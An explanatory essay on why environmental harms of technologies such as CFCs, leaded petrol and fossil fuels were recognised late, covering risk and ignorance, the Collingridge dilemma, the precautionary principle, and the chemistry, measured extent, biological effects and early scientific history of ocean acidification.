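# Ocean acidification, biodiversity loss and other harms underestimated when technologies were adopted

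## Early warnings, uncertainty and the timing of control

Several technologies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries spread worldwide before most of their users understood the ecological damage they would do. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, and the sea absorbs some of it and becomes more acidic, a change called ocean acidification. Trawlers, which drag large nets through the water or along the seabed, helped empty fishing grounds that had lasted for centuries. The insecticide DDT harmed birds as well as insects. Lead in petrol poisoned people, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Several of these technologies also added to biodiversity loss, the decline in the variety of genes, species and ecosystems, which includes shrinking populations as well as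 extinctions. Governments are now deciding whether to let companies mine the deep seabed.

Roughly speaking, CFCs were adopted in good faith and found to be harmful later, but American doctors and physiologists attacked leaded petrol while the industry was still young. Whether anyone gave an early warning is therefore an important difference between these histories. An early warning is a published or official statement, made before a harm is generally accepted, that gives reasons why a technology may cause it. The best-known collection of such warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings*, a set of case histories that the European Environment Agency, a European Union body, published in 2001 and followed with a second volume in 2013.

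### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People who call a technology's effects "uncertain" can mean quite different things. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the 2001 case histories, distinguishes three conditions. One is risk, in which decision-makers know the possible outcomes and the odds of each. A motor insurer, for example, cannot tell which drivers will crash but knows fairly well how many will.

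Under uncertainty, decision-makers know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for estimating their odds. When British vets identified BSE ("mad cow disease") in 1986, officials recognised that people might catch it from beef but judged the risk acceptably small. Nobody had the data to estimate that risk, and some people did catch the disease from beef.

Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. The agency's example is CFCs, which were inert and, by the usual tests, less hazardous than the chemicals they replaced. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Earlier risk assessments had omitted this outcome, rather than judging it unlikely, because nobody had thought of it.

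People can sometimes tell how hard a harm would be to reverse before they know what the harm will be. CFCs were new to nature, persistent, and dispersed through the whole atmosphere. The European Environment Agency argues that a chemist could have worked out from those properties alone that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away.

Sometimes the knowledge exists, but the people deciding do not have it. The agency calls this institutional ignorance, to distinguish it from societal ignorance, in which nobody knows. MTBE, a petrol additive seen as a way to replace lead, is an example. Specialists in engines, combustion and air pollution assessed it, and they largely overlooked available information from another discipline that it persists in groundwater and makes drinking water taste and smell bad. Better communication can cure institutional ignorance, while societal ignorance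 calls for research and for not relying entirely on one product.

### False alarms, missed harms and the burden of proof

A regulator who decides on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning that led to restrictions and later proved wrong, while a missed harm is a real harm on which nobody acted in time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses the statistical terms for these, false positives and false negatives. As in statistical testing, a regulator who guards more strictly against false alarms will miss more harms with the same data.

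Suppose a regulator tests 100 chemicals, ten of them harmful, by measuring some sign of damage in exposed animals. Every measurement varies by chance, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. A harmful chemical shifts the result by two standard errors on average. If the regulator restricts a chemical only when chance alone would produce a result that large less than one time in 20, she will on average restrict four or five of the 90 harmless chemicals and allow between three and four of the ten harmful ones. If she tightens the threshold to one in 100, she will restrict about one harmless chemical and allow about six harmful ones.

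More data can reduce both errors. With four times as many animals, the standard error halves, and at the one-in-100 threshold the regulator now misses, on average, fewer than one of the ten. But data take money and time, and if the chemical is already on sale, exposure continues while she collects them. Environmental monitoring tends to be expensive and therefore small, so a survey that finds nothing may have had no chance of finding anything. The European Environment Agency notes that scientists conventionally hold the false-positive rate to one in 20 or one in 100 and have worried much less about the false-negative rate. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where a wrong result can mislead a whole field, but much less clearly so for a regulator, who has to weigh the harm from a needless restriction against the damage from a missed hazard.

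The standard of proof sets how much evidence is needed, and the burden of proof determines whether those who say a technology is safe or those who say it is harmful must produce it. Under a Swedish chemicals law of 1973, as the agency summarises it, manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt, while the authorities could take precautionary action on a scientific suspicion of risk. American regulators of the solvent benzene worked under nearly the opposite arrangement. Doctors had shown in 1897 that benzene was a powerful bone marrow poison, but a Supreme Court decision obliged the regulators to gather more and more information before they could reduce exposure.

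Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody has done the research, because the other side then wins by default. During the BSE crisis, the British government kept citing the lack of evidence that the disease spread in various ways. Ministers initially assumed that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research on this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. The agency describes this as mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

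### Costs that fall on others, and lock-in

These problems delay action mainly because the people who profit from a technology usually do not pay for its damage. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. The prices of asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (persistent industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment) left out the illness and environmental damage these products caused, which gave each an unearned advantage over its rivals. The European Environment Agency concludes that this kept technically superior substitutes off the market for longer.

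Externalities may also affect what people are willing to believe. Sulphur from British chimneys fell as acid on Scandinavia. Norway accepted the evidence on the cause and seriousness of the damage in 1976, nine years before the British authorities accepted the causal link. The agency does not claim that Britain's interests explain the delay, but it would not be surprised if they had some influence.

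The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and shared. The delay makes this imbalance worse, because the people who gain know it from the start, while those who lose may not find out for decades.

By then the technology may be subject to lock-in, meaning that investment, habits and dependent industries make it hard to abandon. The car is a familiar example, with its roads, filling stations, repair trades and suburbs. An early lead, sometimes gained by chance, can be enough to lock in a technology even when a better one is available.

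Planners can also lock in a technology while believing they are only being careful. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, illustrate one such process, the "hedging circle", with electricity. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which makes the forecast look sound, and the planners build again. Meanwhile, energy efficiency and smaller local sources continue to look riskier.

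### The Collingridge dilemma

The hedging circle comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* contains the field's best-known statement of the timing problem. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, when a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) calls these an early knowledge problem and a late power problem.

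Collingridge argued that knowledge is scarce at first because a technology's effects depend on which products eventually use it, how many of them people buy, and how people rearrange their lives around it. People can learn little of this from a prototype. Control weakens later through what he called entrenchment, which is close to lock-in. Other technologies come to depend on the established one, so changing it means changing them too, and firms, workers and customers acquire an interest in its survival.

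He doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he asked how to make mistakes cheaper to correct. He argued that a society should keep several options open, prefer technologies with low fixed costs when it cannot tell what a remedy would cost, and look for ones whose errors it can find and fix quickly. In later work he listed warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Flexible systems made of small, varied units give up economies of scale.

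The dilemma rests on assumptions that do not always hold. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and they remark that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a more practical objection, that a new technology need not cause harm in a new way. If chemists and doctors already understand the emissions from a new engine or the waste from a new factory, they can foresee much of the damage. On this account, the hardest cases have been those in which scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use, as with CFCs and the build-up of DDT-like chemicals in animals' fat. Carbon dioxide does not fit that pattern, because scientists have known the basic mechanism by which it warms the climate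 for more than a century.

The European Environment Agency also found that, in many of the case histories, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators took decisive action. The dilemma's knowledge problem therefore explains little of the delay in those cases. The explanation has to lie in what happened after that information became available.

### The precautionary principle

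The usual legal answer to the knowledge problem is the precautionary principle. Its most widely cited wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states should apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". It continues: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..." The principle goes back to German environmental policy of the 1970s, where the word was *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight".

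The principle's wording is narrower than its reputation suggests. It rules out one excuse for delay, but it does not require a ban or specify how much evidence makes a threat worth acting on. It also leaves the burden of proof unchanged, though stronger versions of the principle shift it to whoever wants to introduce the technology. Lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. The declaration's next principle deals with externalities and holds that the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution.

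### Three situations and four questions

Accounts of technological harm often run together three situations that call for different explanations.

In some cases the warning came before adoption, or while governments and companies were still deciding. Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference in 1925 that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* dates the American choice of leaded petrol as the main fuel to the same year. This raises the question of why the decision went ahead.

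In other cases, the warning came after adoption but before serious damage. By the 1960s, British farmers were routinely giving antibiotics to livestock. In 1969, an official expert committee under Michael Swann warned that this could lead to resistant bacteria, and said that gaps in knowledge and calls for more research should not delay its recommendations. The government heeded the committee at first, but its advice lost influence over the following decades, and researchers did not properly follow up its concerns until the 1990s. Lock-in, externalities and the standard of proof matter most in such cases, because there is already an established practice to defend and little visible harm to weigh against it.

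There are also harms that nobody foresaw. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and it later caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters. Nobody can reasonably be blamed for ignoring a warning that did not exist, but one can still ask whether the drug was worth any risk, since trials in 1953 had already shown that it did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of mothers.

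A technology can move from one situation to another. CFCs were a case of ignorance until 1974, then of warning after adoption until 1985, when scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.

Four questions help to assess a case: what people knew at adoption, who warned and on what evidence, what response they got, and how long effective action took. The European Environment Agency put similar questions to the contributors to its 2001 case histories, who also had to estimate the costs and benefits of acting or not acting, which they found hardest. The agency asked them to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This matters especially for the question about evidence, because a warning that turned out to be right may have rested on a guess, and officials may have had decent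 grounds for setting it aside.

The delay between a warning and control should be measured up to the point when control becomes effective. After the deadly smogs of the 1950s, British authorities turned to smokeless fuel and taller chimneys, and the air in the cities improved. But the taller chimneys also carried the sulphur further. Measuring only up to the first official response would make Britain look like a prompt success and leave out the effects on forests and waters downwind.

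## How carbon dioxide acidifies seawater and what it has done so far

The chimneys that sent sulphur to Scandinavia also emitted carbon dioxide, which stays in the air far longer than sulphur and spreads around the globe. The sea absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide people emit, according to the European Environment Agency's *Ocean acidification*. This slows global warming, but it also changes the chemistry of seawater in a way chemists could have calculated long before anyone measured it.

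### From dissolved gas to missing carbonate

Once carbon dioxide has dissolved, a little of it reacts with water to form carbonic acid:

CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ H₂CO₃

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways until the two directions balance. Carbonic acid readily gives up a hydrogen ion (a hydrogen atom that has lost its electron), which leaves bicarbonate:

H₂CO₃ ⇌ H⁺ + HCO₃⁻

Bicarbonate can give up another hydrogen ion, which leaves carbonate:

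HCO₃⁻ ⇌ H⁺ + CO₃²⁻

Read from top to bottom, these reactions suggest that more carbon dioxide should mean more carbonate. In fact it means less. Hydrogen ions make water acidic, and most of those that carbonic acid releases soon meet carbonate that was already in the water and combine with it. The last reaction therefore runs backwards, and the overall result is:

CO₂ + H₂O + CO₃²⁻ → 2 HCO₃⁻

Each molecule of carbon dioxide that reacts in this way uses up one carbonate ion. Carbonate is fairly scarce, since roughly nine-tenths of the dissolved inorganic carbon in surface seawater is bicarbonate and carbonate is most of the rest.

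Because carbonate binds hydrogen ions, the sea has acidified much less than it otherwise would have. But this reaction uses up the carbonate. In *Ocean Acidification in the Planetary Boundaries Framework*, Mathesius and Caesar (2026) point to a measurable decline in this buffering, which makes the sea less efficient at absorbing more carbon dioxide.

### The pH scale and the saturation state

Chemists express acidity as pH, the negative base-ten logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions. A fall of one unit means ten times as many hydrogen ions, and a fall of 0.1 means about 26% more, because 10 to the power 0.1 is about 1.26. For example, a kilogram of seawater holds about 6.3 billionths of a mole of hydrogen ions at pH 8.2 and about 7.9 billionths at pH 8.1. People who call the sea "26% more acidic" are referring to this increase in hydrogen ions. Seawater is still slightly alkaline,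 since the neutral point is close to pH 7, and "acidification" describes the direction of change.

In the same example, carbonate falls by somewhat under a fifth. At equilibrium, the ratio of carbonate to bicarbonate is inversely proportional to the concentration of hydrogen ions, so a 26% rise in hydrogen ions cuts the ratio by 21%. Carbonate itself falls by a little less because bicarbonate increases slightly.

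Carbonate matters to animals because corals, oysters and many other creatures build with calcium carbonate, often in the crystal form called aragonite. The aragonite saturation state, written Ω, measures how readily seawater lets aragonite form:

Ω = (calcium concentration × carbonate concentration) ÷ K

The saturation state of aragonite, Ω, is the concentration of calcium ions multiplied by that of carbonate ions, divided by K. K is the value of that product at which aragonite neither forms nor dissolves, and it varies with temperature, salinity and pressure. The calcium concentration hardly changes in the open ocean, so Ω rises and falls with the carbonate concentration. When Ω is below 1, bare aragonite dissolves.

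Building a shell is not necessarily easy when Ω is above 1. According to Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025) in *Ocean Acidification*, seawater deposits aragonite by itself only at very high saturation. Living things make most of the calcium carbonate in the sea, and building and maintaining a shell takes them more energy as Ω falls. Cold water holds more carbon dioxide, which is one reason Ω is more than twice as high in the tropics as near the poles.

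### What the measurements show

The pH of the whole ocean can't be measured directly, so the European Union's Copernicus Marine Service estimates a global average for each year since 1985 from measurements at sea, satellite data and known relationships between them. The European Environment Agency reports that this average fell from 8.11 in 1985 to 8.04 in 2024, which means acidity rose by about 18%.

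The tenth Copernicus Ocean State Report, published on 30 September 2026, puts the rise in ocean acidity since 1985 at around 17%, according to CP24's *Scientists deliver 'starkest warning yet' of profound changes sweeping the planet's oceans* (2026). EcoPortal's *Copernicus Marine advierte que la acidez del océano creció un 17 %* (2026) gives 2025 as the end of that period. A separate dataset from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, presented in ESA's *Global ocean acidification increase* (2024), shows an 18% rise between 1982 and 2022. The difference between 17% and 18% is not meaningful, because a change of 0.01 in the fall in pH changes the result by nearly three percentage points.

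Published figures for the rise in ocean acidity since pre-industrial times vary, and some do not match the pH values printed beside them. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives a rise of 30–40% alongside a pH fall of around 0.1, but a fall of 0.1 works out at a 26% rise. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth gives a rise of "roughly 30%" alongside a pH fall from 8.2 to 8.04, which works out at about 45%.

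Part of the confusion comes from the end date. *Ocean Acidification* (2025), a review, gives the fall of 0.1 in pH as an estimate for the year 2000 and puts the more recent decline at about 0.0017 a year. Adding 24 years at that rate makes the fall about 0.14 by 2024, a 38% rise in acidity. Rounding causes even more confusion, because "0.1" can stand for anything from 0.05 to 0.15, or a rise of 12% to 41%. The starting point is also uncertain, because nobody measured pH in 1750. Researchers calculate it from the carbon dioxide in old air bubbles in ice, using models of the ocean. "About 30%" is a fair figure for the turn of the century, but near 40% is better for the mid-2020s.

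### A boundary for the whole ocean

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits for global environmental processes beyond which the risk of serious change rises. They set the limit for acidification at a 20% fall in the average Ω of the sea's surface from its pre-industrial value. They wanted to keep Ω above 1 in polar surface waters and leave most warm-water coral reefs with adequate conditions for growth. A 2023 assessment estimated the fall at 19%, just inside the limit.

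Findlay and colleagues revised that estimate. They put today's average Ω at 2.90, slightly higher than the 2.8 used in 2023. Measured from the old baseline, that would be a fall of only 16%. But they also reconsidered the baseline, because carbon dioxide had already risen a little between 1750 and 1850. Pre-industrial Ω ranges from 3.44 to 3.57, depending on the starting year. Allowing for this and for differences between models, they estimated the fall at 17.3%, plus or minus 5.0 points, against a limit of 20%, plus or minus 5.3.

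The paper's title, "another planetary boundary crossed", is stronger than its result. The average had entered the margin of error around the 20% limit, but the best estimate was still short of the limit itself.

The case is stronger for particular parts of the ocean. By 2020, Ω had fallen by more than 20% across 40% of the surface, 44% of the area at a depth of 50 metres, 58% at 100 metres and 61% at 200 metres. Each share has an error of about ten percentage points. As a precaution, all of them are measured against the higher 1750 baseline, which makes them larger. Deeper water has less carbonate because bacteria and animals release carbon dioxide as they break down sinking organic matter. At the surface, 87% of the Southern Ocean had passed the 20% limit, compared with only 15% of the central Atlantic.

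The researchers then examined how these changes affect three groups of animals. For each group, they used experiments and the animals' current range to choose a value of Ω below which conditions become marginal, then calculated how much of the relevant sea had a lower Ω. Pteropods are small swimming snails that many polar animals eat, and bivalves include oysters and mussels.

| Animals and waters | Marginal below Ω of | Area marginal in 1750 | In 2020 | If Ω fell 10% | If Ω fell 20% |
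|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals, 40°S to 40°N, top 25 m | 3.5 | 11% | 54% | 28% | 67% |
| Polar pteropods, mild shell damage, top 200 m | 1.5 | 19% | 80% | 57% | 76% |
| Polar pteropods, severe shell damage, top 200 m | 1.2 | 0% | 16% | 3% | 19% |
| Bivalves, coastal waters, top 25 m | 1.8 | 6% | 19% | 11% | 16% |

The paper describes the increases since 1750 as habitat reductions of 43% for corals, up to 61% for polar pteropods and 13% for coastal bivalves. The coral and pteropod figures are percentage points of sea area. Corals have lost closer to half of the water that was suitable for them in 1750, but most of that water never had a reef in it. Many existing reefs are still in water where Ω exceeds 3.5, and a coral in marginal water may be growing slowly without being close to death.

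The bivalve estimate is probably the weakest. Global models represent coastal waters poorly, and the threshold leans heavily on one species, the Pacific oyster.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that a limit of a 20% fall is too lax and propose 10% instead. Parts of the sea surface first passed the 10% limit in the 1980s, and all of it had by the 2000s. Even a 10% fall puts more than half of polar pteropods' habitat past the threshold for mild shell damage, and the researchers describe it as the lower end of a range of increasing risk.

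In September 2025 the Potsdam institute's annual Planetary Health Check declared the existing 20% boundary breached. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* reports an average Ω of 2.84, just below the limit of 2.86. That limit is 80% of the 1750 value, 3.57. With the older baseline of 3.44, the limit would have been 2.75 and the ocean would not yet have crossed it. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the 2026 Health Check keeps acidification among the seven breached boundaries but places it in the zone of increasing risk, below the high-risk zone that climate change has entered.

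Findlay and Feely, two of the scientists behind the 10% proposal, have since questioned the measure itself. In *Revisiting the ocean acidification planetary boundary* (2026), they argue that the 20% limit meets neither of the aims that justified it. Aragonite saturation is already below 1 in parts of the Arctic, and in some, such as the Siberian shelf, it may have been below 1 at times before industrialization. Keeping all warm-water reefs in good conditions would require limiting the fall in saturation to 15%.

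Findlay and Feely also doubt that aragonite saturation (Ω) is the right measure. Biologists generally find that pH affects a wider range of bodily processes than Ω does, including in animals without shells. Researchers can also reconstruct past pH from boron in ancient sediments and shells, but they have no widely accepted way to reconstruct past Ω. Findlay and Feely favour pH or the concentration of hydrogen ions, and suggest that a limit might be set where the sea leaves its natural range of variation rather than at a "somewhat arbitrary" single value.

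Since 2009, critics have objected to relying on aragonite alone, and Mathesius and Caesar of the Potsdam institute are now re-examining the choice of indicator, the neglect of deeper water and the use of one global threshold. These disputes are about where to set a limit on a gradual change, not whether the chemistry is changing. Still, a political target that depends on a difference of 0.02 in Ω will look precarious to anyone who checks it.

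### Oysters, a reef and the behaviour of fish

The clearest damage so far occurred at the Whiskey Creek hatchery in Oregon, which raises Pacific oyster larvae in water pumped from Netarts Bay and sells them to growers. In 2007 the larvae began dying in large numbers. The staff suspected a bacterium, but treating the water for it did not end the losses.

In *The Pacific oyster, Crassostrea gigas, shows negative correlation to naturally elevated carbon dioxide levels* (2012), Alan Barton and colleagues compared batches of larvae from summer 2009 with the chemistry of the water at the intake. Winds on that coast periodically draw up deep water rich in carbon dioxide, so Ω swung from below 0.8 to above 3.2 within a season. Batches that spent their first 48 hours in water with low Ω went on to produce less. They grew normally at first and fell behind later, which helps explain why the cause was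 hard to spot.

Findlay and colleagues used this relationship to estimate that production stops at an Ω of about 1.75, well above the level at which aragonite dissolves. The usual explanation is that a larva has to build its first shell within about two days using the energy stored in the egg, and has none to spare if building the shell takes more.

Water chemistry is by far the most likely cause of the decline, because production recovered after hatcheries began to monitor their intake and add sodium carbonate when Ω was low. The correlation from one hatchery would be weak evidence alone, since upwelled water also differs from surface water in other ways, such as temperature and oxygen. The recovery doesn't show how much emissions contributed. Upwelling sometimes made this water corrosive before industrialization, and acidification has made such episodes more frequent and more intense. Findlay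 and colleagues know of no other case in which episodes of acidified water have killed off a population.

The water around coral reefs has been warming as well as acidifying, so researchers who find slower growth in a survey cannot easily separate the causes. To isolate the effect of acidity, Rebecca Albright and colleagues made the water over a living reef less acidic in *Reversal of ocean acidification enhances net coral reef calcification* (2016). They worked on a reef flat at One Tree Island, in Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where the water flows steadily in one direction at low tide. On 15 days they released a dye and sodium hydroxide into the current. The sodium hydroxide, an alkali, brought the water closer to its pre-industrial state. On another seven days they released only the dye.

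The researchers could use the dye to measure the reef's response because corals and other organisms remove alkalinity from the water when they make calcium carbonate, but do not take up dye. About 17% of the added alkalinity disappeared as the water crossed the reef, whereas alkali and dye would have thinned out together if the organisms had not responded to the addition. The researchers calculated that the reef as a whole was adding calcium carbonate about 7% faster.

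This is direct evidence that acidification was already slowing that reef's growth, but it comes from one reef over a few weeks, and each treatment lasted for only part of the tide. The method also measures the balance between building and dissolving, so it cannot show whether corals were building faster or old skeleton and sand were dissolving more slowly. In a companion experiment published in 2018, Albright and colleagues instead added carbon dioxide to the water to mimic conditions projected for late this century, and net growth fell by about a third.

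Research on fish behaviour has gone much less well. From 2009 Philip Munday, Danielle Dixson and colleagues published a series of experiments in which young reef fish, kept in water with the carbon dioxide levels expected around 2100, lost their normal responses to smell. Clownfish larvae, which normally avoid the scent of a predator, swam towards it. The effects were enormous for this kind of research, and they suggested that acidification might devastate fish even though they have no shells.

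Timothy Clark and colleagues then spent three years trying to reproduce the findings, with more than 900 fish of six species. In *Ocean acidification does not impair the behaviour of coral reef fishes* (2020), they reported that carbon dioxide at the levels expected by the end of the century had negligible effects on whether fish avoided a predator's scent, how active they were and whether they preferred to turn left or right. Their simulations also indicated that the combination of large effects and little variation between individual fish in several of the earlier studies was highly improbable.

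In *Methods matter in repeating ocean acidification studies* (2020), Munday, Dixson and colleagues replied that Clark's team had not really repeated their work. The team had not tested some of the key species, including the clownfish whose larvae were used in the best-known experiments. It had also used fish of different ages and histories, and had changed the methods in ways that made an effect harder to detect.

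The objection somewhat weakens the claim that no reef fish are affected. It does less to support the original findings, because the earlier papers described a dramatic effect in several species, and an effect that large would be expected to persist despite moderate changes in method. Jeff Clements and colleagues, including members of Clark's team, later compared 91 studies in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect" in the impacts of ocean acidification on fish behavior* (2022). They found that the average effect had shrunk about tenfold within a decade and that the largest effects tended to come from studies with few fish. This is the usual pattern when striking early results owe much to chance or error and journals prefer to publish them.

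The chemistry of ocean acidification is more certain than some of the claims about its effects on animals. There is good evidence that acidification harms oyster larvae and reef growth, and reasonable evidence that it harms pteropods, whose shells researchers have found damaged in the wild. The evidence that it greatly changes how fish behave is poor.

### How long recovery takes

The European Environment Agency reports projections that pH will fall by a further 0.15 to 0.5 by 2100, depending on emissions. A fall of 0.15 would raise the concentration of hydrogen ions by about 40%, and a fall of 0.5 would more than triple it. In the models Findlay and colleagues used, some of the ocean surface stays within the 20% boundary only if emissions are low, and in that case the area within it begins to grow again by the end of the century.

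Surface water can respond that quickly because it exchanges carbon dioxide with the air within about a year. If the concentration in the air fell, surface water would release some of its carbon dioxide. Deep water cannot do this until it returns to the surface, which takes centuries and in places more than a thousand years.

In *Long-term response of oceans to CO₂ removal from the atmosphere* (2015), Sabine Mathesius and colleagues simulated high emissions followed by the extraction of carbon dioxide from the air on a scale far beyond anything now possible. After several centuries of extraction, the deep ocean still had not returned to its earlier condition, even when the air had.

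Without such removal, recovery depends on slow geological processes. Over thousands of years, acidified water reaches the seabed and dissolves old carbonate sediments, which restores the carbonate the water has lost. The weathering of rocks on land then removes the remaining excess carbon dioxide from the air and sea over hundreds of thousands of years. The Royal Society estimated in *Ocean acidification due to increasing atmospheric carbon dioxide* (2005) that seawater would take tens of thousands of years to return to roughly its pre-industrial chemistry.

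A rough precedent occurred about 56 million years ago, when a large release of carbon warmed the planet and acidified the sea. James Zachos and colleagues drilled into the floor of the South Atlantic and found that carbonate had vanished from the deep sediments within a few thousand years and had taken more than 100,000 years to return fully.

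## Why ocean acidification was calculable long before it was recognised

The reactions that acidify seawater were standard chemistry by the 1930s. Anyone who knew how much carbon dioxide the air would hold could estimate the effect on the sea's surface, because at equilibrium:

H⁺ in the water = K × (CO₂ in the air ÷ HCO₃⁻ in the water)

In seawater at equilibrium with the air, at a given temperature and salinity, the hydrogen ion concentration is proportional to the carbon dioxide in the air divided by the bicarbonate in the water. If carbon dioxide in the air rises by a quarter, bicarbonate rises by only about 4%, so the hydrogen ion concentration rises by about 20% and pH falls by about 0.08.

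Calculating how added carbon dioxide changes the ocean's pH is awkward because it requires finding the bicarbonate concentration. Pilson (2014), in *Changing pH in the Surface Ocean*, suspects that chemists neglected the effect because it looked small and was "rather troublesome to calculate". But they could have known the direction of the pH change since 1896, when Svante Arrhenius first roughly estimated how much carbon dioxide people might add to the air.

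### What the early authors calculated and what they left out

In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar used a slide rule to estimate how far carbon dioxide from fuel would warm the planet. He called the sea "a giant regulator of carbon dioxide" and allowed for the amount it would absorb. Peter Brewer, an ocean chemist who took part in much of the later research, points out in *A short history of ocean acidification science in the 20th century* (2013) that Callendar had all the equations he needed to calculate the change in pH. According to Brewer, Callendar noted that the sea's alkalinity would stay the same but did not mention pH.

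The calculated fall in pH would probably not have worried Callendar. He expected carbon dioxide to reach 373 parts per million in about 2200, which implies a fall of roughly 0.1 over more than 250 years. Carbon dioxide reached that level around 2000. His physics was good, but he badly underestimated how much fuel people would burn.

The geologist William Rubey came closer to describing a danger. In a 1951 address he observed that sedimentary rocks hold about 600 times as much carbon as the air, the waters and living things combined. If a hundredth of it suddenly returned to the air and sea, he wrote, "many species of marine organisms would probably be exterminated". Rubey was discussing the balance between volcanic acids and weathering rock over geological time, not the burning of fossil fuels. His hundredth was also about six times all the carbon in the air, waters and living things, and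 roughly a hundred times the carbon in the recoverable coal, oil and gas that American government advisers estimated in 1965.

In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, predicted that burning fossil fuels would raise carbon dioxide in the air by 20 to 40% in the coming decades. They also estimated how quickly the sea would take up its share. Their forecast implies a fall in seawater pH of 0.07 to 0.12. They did not calculate this, though Brewer remarks that they easily could have.

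In 1959 two Swedish meteorologists, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, calculated the sea's uptake of carbon dioxide in detail. According to Pilson, they showed that more carbon dioxide in the air lowers both the pH of seawater and its carbonate. They were trying to find out how much of the gas would stay in the air, and the change in pH was a step in that calculation.

In the same year the Swedish chemist Lars Gunnar Sillén asked an international congress why the pH of the sea is about 8.2. He described the sea as the result of a gigantic titration, a procedure in which a chemist adds acid to a base until they cancel out. Volcanoes had supplied the acids and weathered rock the bases. Near the point where the two cancel out, a little extra acid changes the pH a great deal, and Sillén calculated that the planet was within about 0.5% of that point. In the published version of his talk, which appeared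 in 1961, he called the sea's pH "somewhat precarious", but his subject was the long history of the oceans and he did not warn about burning fuel.

### The 1965 report to President Johnson

In November 1965 the White House released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a broad survey of pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee, with an appendix on carbon dioxide. Revelle chaired the group that wrote the appendix, and its members were exceptionally well qualified to think about the chemistry of seawater. They included the geochemists Wallace Broecker and Harmon Craig, and Charles David Keeling, who had begun the continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

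The appendix has a short passage on rising acidity in fresh water. The group expected carbon dioxide in the air to rise by 25% by 2000. It calculated that hydrogen ions in lakes, rivers and groundwater would rise by the same proportion, lowering pH by about 0.1, and concluded that this would have "no significant effect on most plants". The appendix discusses the sea as a store for carbon dioxide and as water that would grow warmer, with effects on the cod fishery, but does not mention its acidity.

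The advisers' calculation for fresh water applies almost unchanged to the sea. The only difference is that bicarbonate in seawater increases slightly, which reduces the fall in pH from 0.1 to 0.08. The advisers even took a figure for the buffering of seawater from Bolin and Eriksson, whose paper contained the pH calculation. Scientists now estimate that the pH of the sea's surface had fallen by about 0.1 by 2000, which matches the figure the advisers published for fresh water.

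The group used measurements of radioactive carbon in tree rings to calculate that the sea had taken up only about 15% of the added carbon dioxide, which may have made the sea seem safe. Uptake was this low because only the top few hundred metres mix with the air within decades. This slow mixing also concentrates acidification in the surface water, where most corals and many shelled animals live.

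### Fairhall, Whitfield and the foreseeable future

The first published warnings about marine life seem to have come from outsiders. In 1973 the American chemist Arthur Fairhall warned in *Nature* that fossil carbon dioxide accumulating in the air and sea could harm marine organisms. Karl-Erik Zimen and F. K. Altenhein made a similar point in a German journal the same year.

Michael Whitfield, a British marine chemist, answered Fairhall in *Nature* within months. He wrote that from "the chemist's point of view", "serious environmental effects are not likely in the foreseeable future". That June, Whitfield (1974) argued in *Temperature, fossil CO2 accumulation and carbonate ion concentration* that even if the forecasts for the end of the century were correct, they did not imply "catastrophic decreases" in carbonate at 25 °C. He added that two important points were unresolved. Fairhall and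 Erickson (1975) continued the argument in *Future impact of fossil CO2 on the sea*, and Whitfield replied again.

The temperature matters because water at 25 °C is tropical, and tropical water has the most carbonate to lose. Chemists showed in the 1980s that seawater near the poles would be the first to become corrosive to aragonite, sometime in the twenty-first century, while tropical seawater would not become corrosive. A calculation for 25 °C could therefore be correct but fail to identify the waters that would be affected first.

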